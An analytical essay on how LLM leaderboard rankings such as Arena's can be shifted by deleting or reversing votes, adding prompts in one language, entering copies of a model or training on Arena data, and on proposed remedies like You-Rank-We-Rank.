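Deleting even an upset changes a model's score very little. The text votes cover 64 models, so the average model was in about 1,800 battles. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2 across those battles, deleting one upset loss adds just under half a point to the model's score. Two deletions can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are within about a point of each other. Huang and colleagues needed 38 deletions to change the leader after first removing every battle involving the runner-up, and 63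 after removing every battle involving the models in second to fifth place.

### How much does a two-vote reversal matter?

Under the same assumptions, each score has a 95% interval of about ±18 points, so a one-point lead is almost no evidence of which model is better. The two models were also previews of the same product, released less than three months apart, so a buyer who picked the worse one would probably have lost little.

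Huang and colleagues chose the two votes because they had the most influence. When they instead deleted 1% of the text votes at random, or about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it kept first place in 97. They also tested the ranks that Arena derived from confidence intervals at the time, which allowed several models to share first place. Changing the group in first place took 29 deletions. The two-vote result therefore matters less to readers who already treat overlapping intervals as ties, though 29 is still a small number of votes.

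The percentages exaggerate the contrast between Arena and MT-Bench. MT-Bench has only six models, so the average model takes part in a third of its votes, compared with 3% of Arena's. The share of all votes that had to be deleted was nearly 800 times as large for MT-Bench as for Arena, but the ratio falls to about 74 when deletions are measured against the average model's battles.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is stable because it uses expert judges and carefully chosen questions. The judges' expertise is unlikely to be the main reason, because MT-Bench was also fairly stable with an AI judge, when changing the ranking took 40 deletions out of 2,400. Arena's text battles were fragile with both human and AI judges. Larger differences in quality between MT-Bench's models would explain this pattern, and so would questions that show those differences more clearly.

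The two upsets also don't show that Arena's voters are careless. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. But a search for votes that keep a strong model's ranking low will find surprising ones, however good the other votes are. An organiser could still use the method to find influential votes and check them by hand, as long as it didn't delete votes just because it disagreed with them.

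Some upsets could have more influence under Arena's present scoring than in the test by Huang and colleagues, which didn't use pair reweighting. Arena's reweighting gives more weight to rare match-ups, which often pair a strong model with a weak one. An upset is most surprising in those match-ups.

### Reversing votes and removing whole models

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed votes, added votes and the removal of whole models. On the same 57,477 votes, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Reversing a vote usually affects the ranking more than deleting it, because it removes one result and adds the opposite.

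Their search needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues' search needed two, and 179 rather than 18 on the web-development votes. Differences in the fitting may explain part of the gap, but both searches rely on approximations and neither is certain to find the smallest possible set of deletions. A large number is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is stable, because the search may have missed a smaller set.

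Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake its neighbour by enough that the two models' confidence intervals didn't overlap. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes as swapping the two. In the Arena text data, the models in 22nd and 23rd place swapped after two deletions, and their intervals stopped overlapping after 19. The researchers chose this pair because it was the closest to passing the test, so most neighbouring models should be harder to separate.

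The overall order was much more stable than first place. Thirty reversals chosen to disturb the entire text ranking as much as possible lowered its rank correlation with the original to about 0.985, which means fewer than 1% of all pairs of models changed order. Thirty random reversals had almost no effect.

Removing one heavily connected model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, had a larger effect. It changed the ranks of 28 of the other models, one of them by ten places, and made five changes to the membership of the top ten. About 1.5% of pairs changed order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues link this result to retiring models, but a retired model's past battles still count towards Arena's scores, so the experiment more closely resembles deleting the model's whole record.

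### Adding prompts in one language

Deleting votes tests how much a ranking depends on particular results. Fleisig and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the mix of prompts by adding battles to a set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language.

Adding prompts in a single language raised some models by as many as 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian prompts, Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots. For some models, 500 extra battles were enough to change their rank.

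These figures probably overstate how much the models' real abilities differ by language. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 battles, and in 20 battles among 55 models, each model appears less than once on average. A model could rank first in such a language because of one lucky win, and adding 10,000 copied battles would repeat that win about 500 times. In the paper's regression, models rose further when their best language had fewer battles, which is what we would expect if luck played a large part.

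Fleisig and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups based on Arena's labels for complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and maths. Models still rose by up to 14 places, so luck in rare languages may not be the whole explanation.

Here too, places can exaggerate a change in score. Models just below a cluster of slightly stronger ones tended to rise furthest.

More votes don't protect a ranking if the mix of battles changes by the same proportion. Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size and found that adding the same percentage of battles moved models about as far. Adding 500 battles to 100,000 is proportionally the same as adding about 46,000 to the text leaderboard of November 2026. That is a lot for one group of users to supply, but the surge in Russian prompts up to December 2024 was a far larger share of the total.

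Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A surge of prompts in one language would then have less effect on the ranking, but someone would have to choose the groups. Giving English and Scots equal weight would also produce a ranking that suits few users.

### Adding copies of other models

Fleisig and colleagues next kept the prompts the same and added up to ten copies of one existing model, each with the original's battle record. For each model in the table, they chose the copies that raised its rank most. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, but the average gain was only 2.7 places. When they combined copies with extra prompts in one language, one model rose 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten.

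Adding copies of a model can change the ranking because scores roughly follow average win rates. If A does unusually well against C, ten more copies of C help A more than they help its rivals. If the Bradley-Terry formula described every pair perfectly, the copies would not give A this advantage. The copies in this experiment also repeated any luck in C's original battles. Real copies would collect fresh votes, so some of the 15-place jump would probably disappear.

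Models that were already in the data had smaller effects. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. Removing the most influential family moved a given model by one to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random could explain some of these shifts but not all.

The proposed correction gives more weight to wins by models that do well head to head. At the best setting, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to eight. But the average best gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8, and the original order changed too. At full strength, that average rose to 4.4 places. The correction would limit the most extreme cases, but the ranking would still depend on which models enter.

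### Entering near-copies of one's own model

A developer could also gain by entering copies of its own model, even if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* compares each extra copy to a lottery ticket. Each copy gets its own votes, so some rank higher by luck, and the developer can advertise whichever ranks highest. Best-of-N selection before a launch benefits a developer in the same way, but here all the copies appear in public.

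If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, the field grows to 14 and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. The paper proves more generally that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains by entering another copy of any model that has a real chance, but no certainty, of winning a table the developer cares about.

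To estimate the gain, the paper took Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated new votes from the Bradley-Terry formula. It then entered up to five copies of each model and recorded the best rank among them. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair, and almost zero for the very best models.

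The simulation isolates luck well because it assumes that every voter follows the formula. It also gives each new copy a full set of votes without taking any from other models. On a site with a limited number of visitors, copies would use up battles and make every model's score less certain.

### Making developers choose in advance

*Strategic Candidacy* proposes a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer must rank its own models, and the leaderboard then lowers any score that contradicts that ranking. A model's published score is the lowest of its own fitted score and the fitted scores of all the models its developer ranked above it.

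Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1500 and Y scores 1515, the rule lowers Y's score to 1500. If the scores are reversed, both stand. Either way, the developer's best score is the one X earned, so entering Y doesn't provide a second chance at a higher score. The rule doesn't require proof that the two are copies, which would be hard to get for models whose inner workings are secret.

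In the paper's simulations, this rule removed almost all the gain from copies, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. When developers ranked their models correctly, the rule produced a table closer to the true order than the ordinary table was. The table usually stayed closer when developers made mistakes, and lost its advantage only when a developer ranking of about 300 models had roughly 300 pairs in the wrong order.

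But the rule can hurt an honest developer. Suppose a company's strongest model is closed and a slightly weaker one is open-weight. If the closed model has bad luck with its votes, the rule lowers the open one too, which may then lose first place among open models. The company could protect the open model by falsely ranking it above the closed one. Applying the rule separately within each table would remove the incentive to lie, but two models might then appear in different orders in different tables.

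A variant ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly. With unlimited votes, the variant would recover the true order even if every developer had ranked its models badly. Neither version fully deals with developers that keep adding models and changing their rankings after seeing the results, as they could on a live leaderboard.

### Training on Arena's data

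Developers can also train a model to do better on the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors send. In the 2025 audit, researchers tested this by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the family behind Cohere's Command models. They trained each version for the same number of steps but varied the share of training data from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction, multilingual, maths and coding data.

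The auditors tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare the version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
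| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% for the version without Arena data to 49.9% for the version with the most, a relative increase that the auditors reported as a 112% gain. On the Elo scale, the first version trailed Llama by 205 points and the second was level with it. The auditors made little effort to optimise the training, so a determined developer might gain more.

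LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so a gain there doesn't establish a gain on the live site. The auditors had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a reported 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't guarantee that a change to one model will have the same effect on both, especially if the training teaches habits that GPT-4o rates higher than people do. LMArena is right that the 112% gain on ArenaHard doesn't predict Arena scores.

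The experiment still supports the narrower claim that, with the amount of training held constant, Arena data made this model much better at answering Arena's prompts, as judged by an AI. The data did not improve the model's results on a test of knowledge. Unequal access to the data is therefore a plausible source of advantage on the leaderboard.

It is less clear that the model had merely adapted to Arena. MMLU measures whether a model picks the right option, and a chatbot can become clearer and more helpful without knowing more facts. The other training data may also have contained too little ordinary conversation, so chats from almost any source might have helped. A better test would also train a version on an equal amount of conversation from another site, then ask people to judge all the versions on new prompts from both sites. If the Arena-trained version won only on Arena's prompts,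 the case for narrow adaptation would be much stronger.

### What developers gain from tuning to a leaderboard

A company can benefit from tuning its model for a leaderboard even when the tuning does little for other users. Suppose company A's model is ten points better than company B's, and either company can gain 20 points on the leaderboard through extra training. If neither does the training, A leads by ten. If only B does, B leads by ten. If both do, A still leads by ten, but both have paid for the training. Neither can safely skip it, because the other could then take first place. If B has more data from the leaderboard and can gain 40 points, B wins even when both companies train.

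Chen, Zhang and Hardt study this kind of contest in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). In their model, a benchmark's organiser sets the rules, and developers then decide how much to invest in improvements specific to that benchmark. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes the main question as whether the models end up ranked by their underlying quality once every developer has responded to the incentives.

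Chen, Zhang and Hardt also analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, which trains every model for the task before comparing them. In the example, A and B would get the same preparation, so B would gain less from its private preparation. The remedy is easiest to apply to a fixed test and models that anyone can train. Arena's prompts keep changing, and its organisers can't retrain a closed model without its developer's help.
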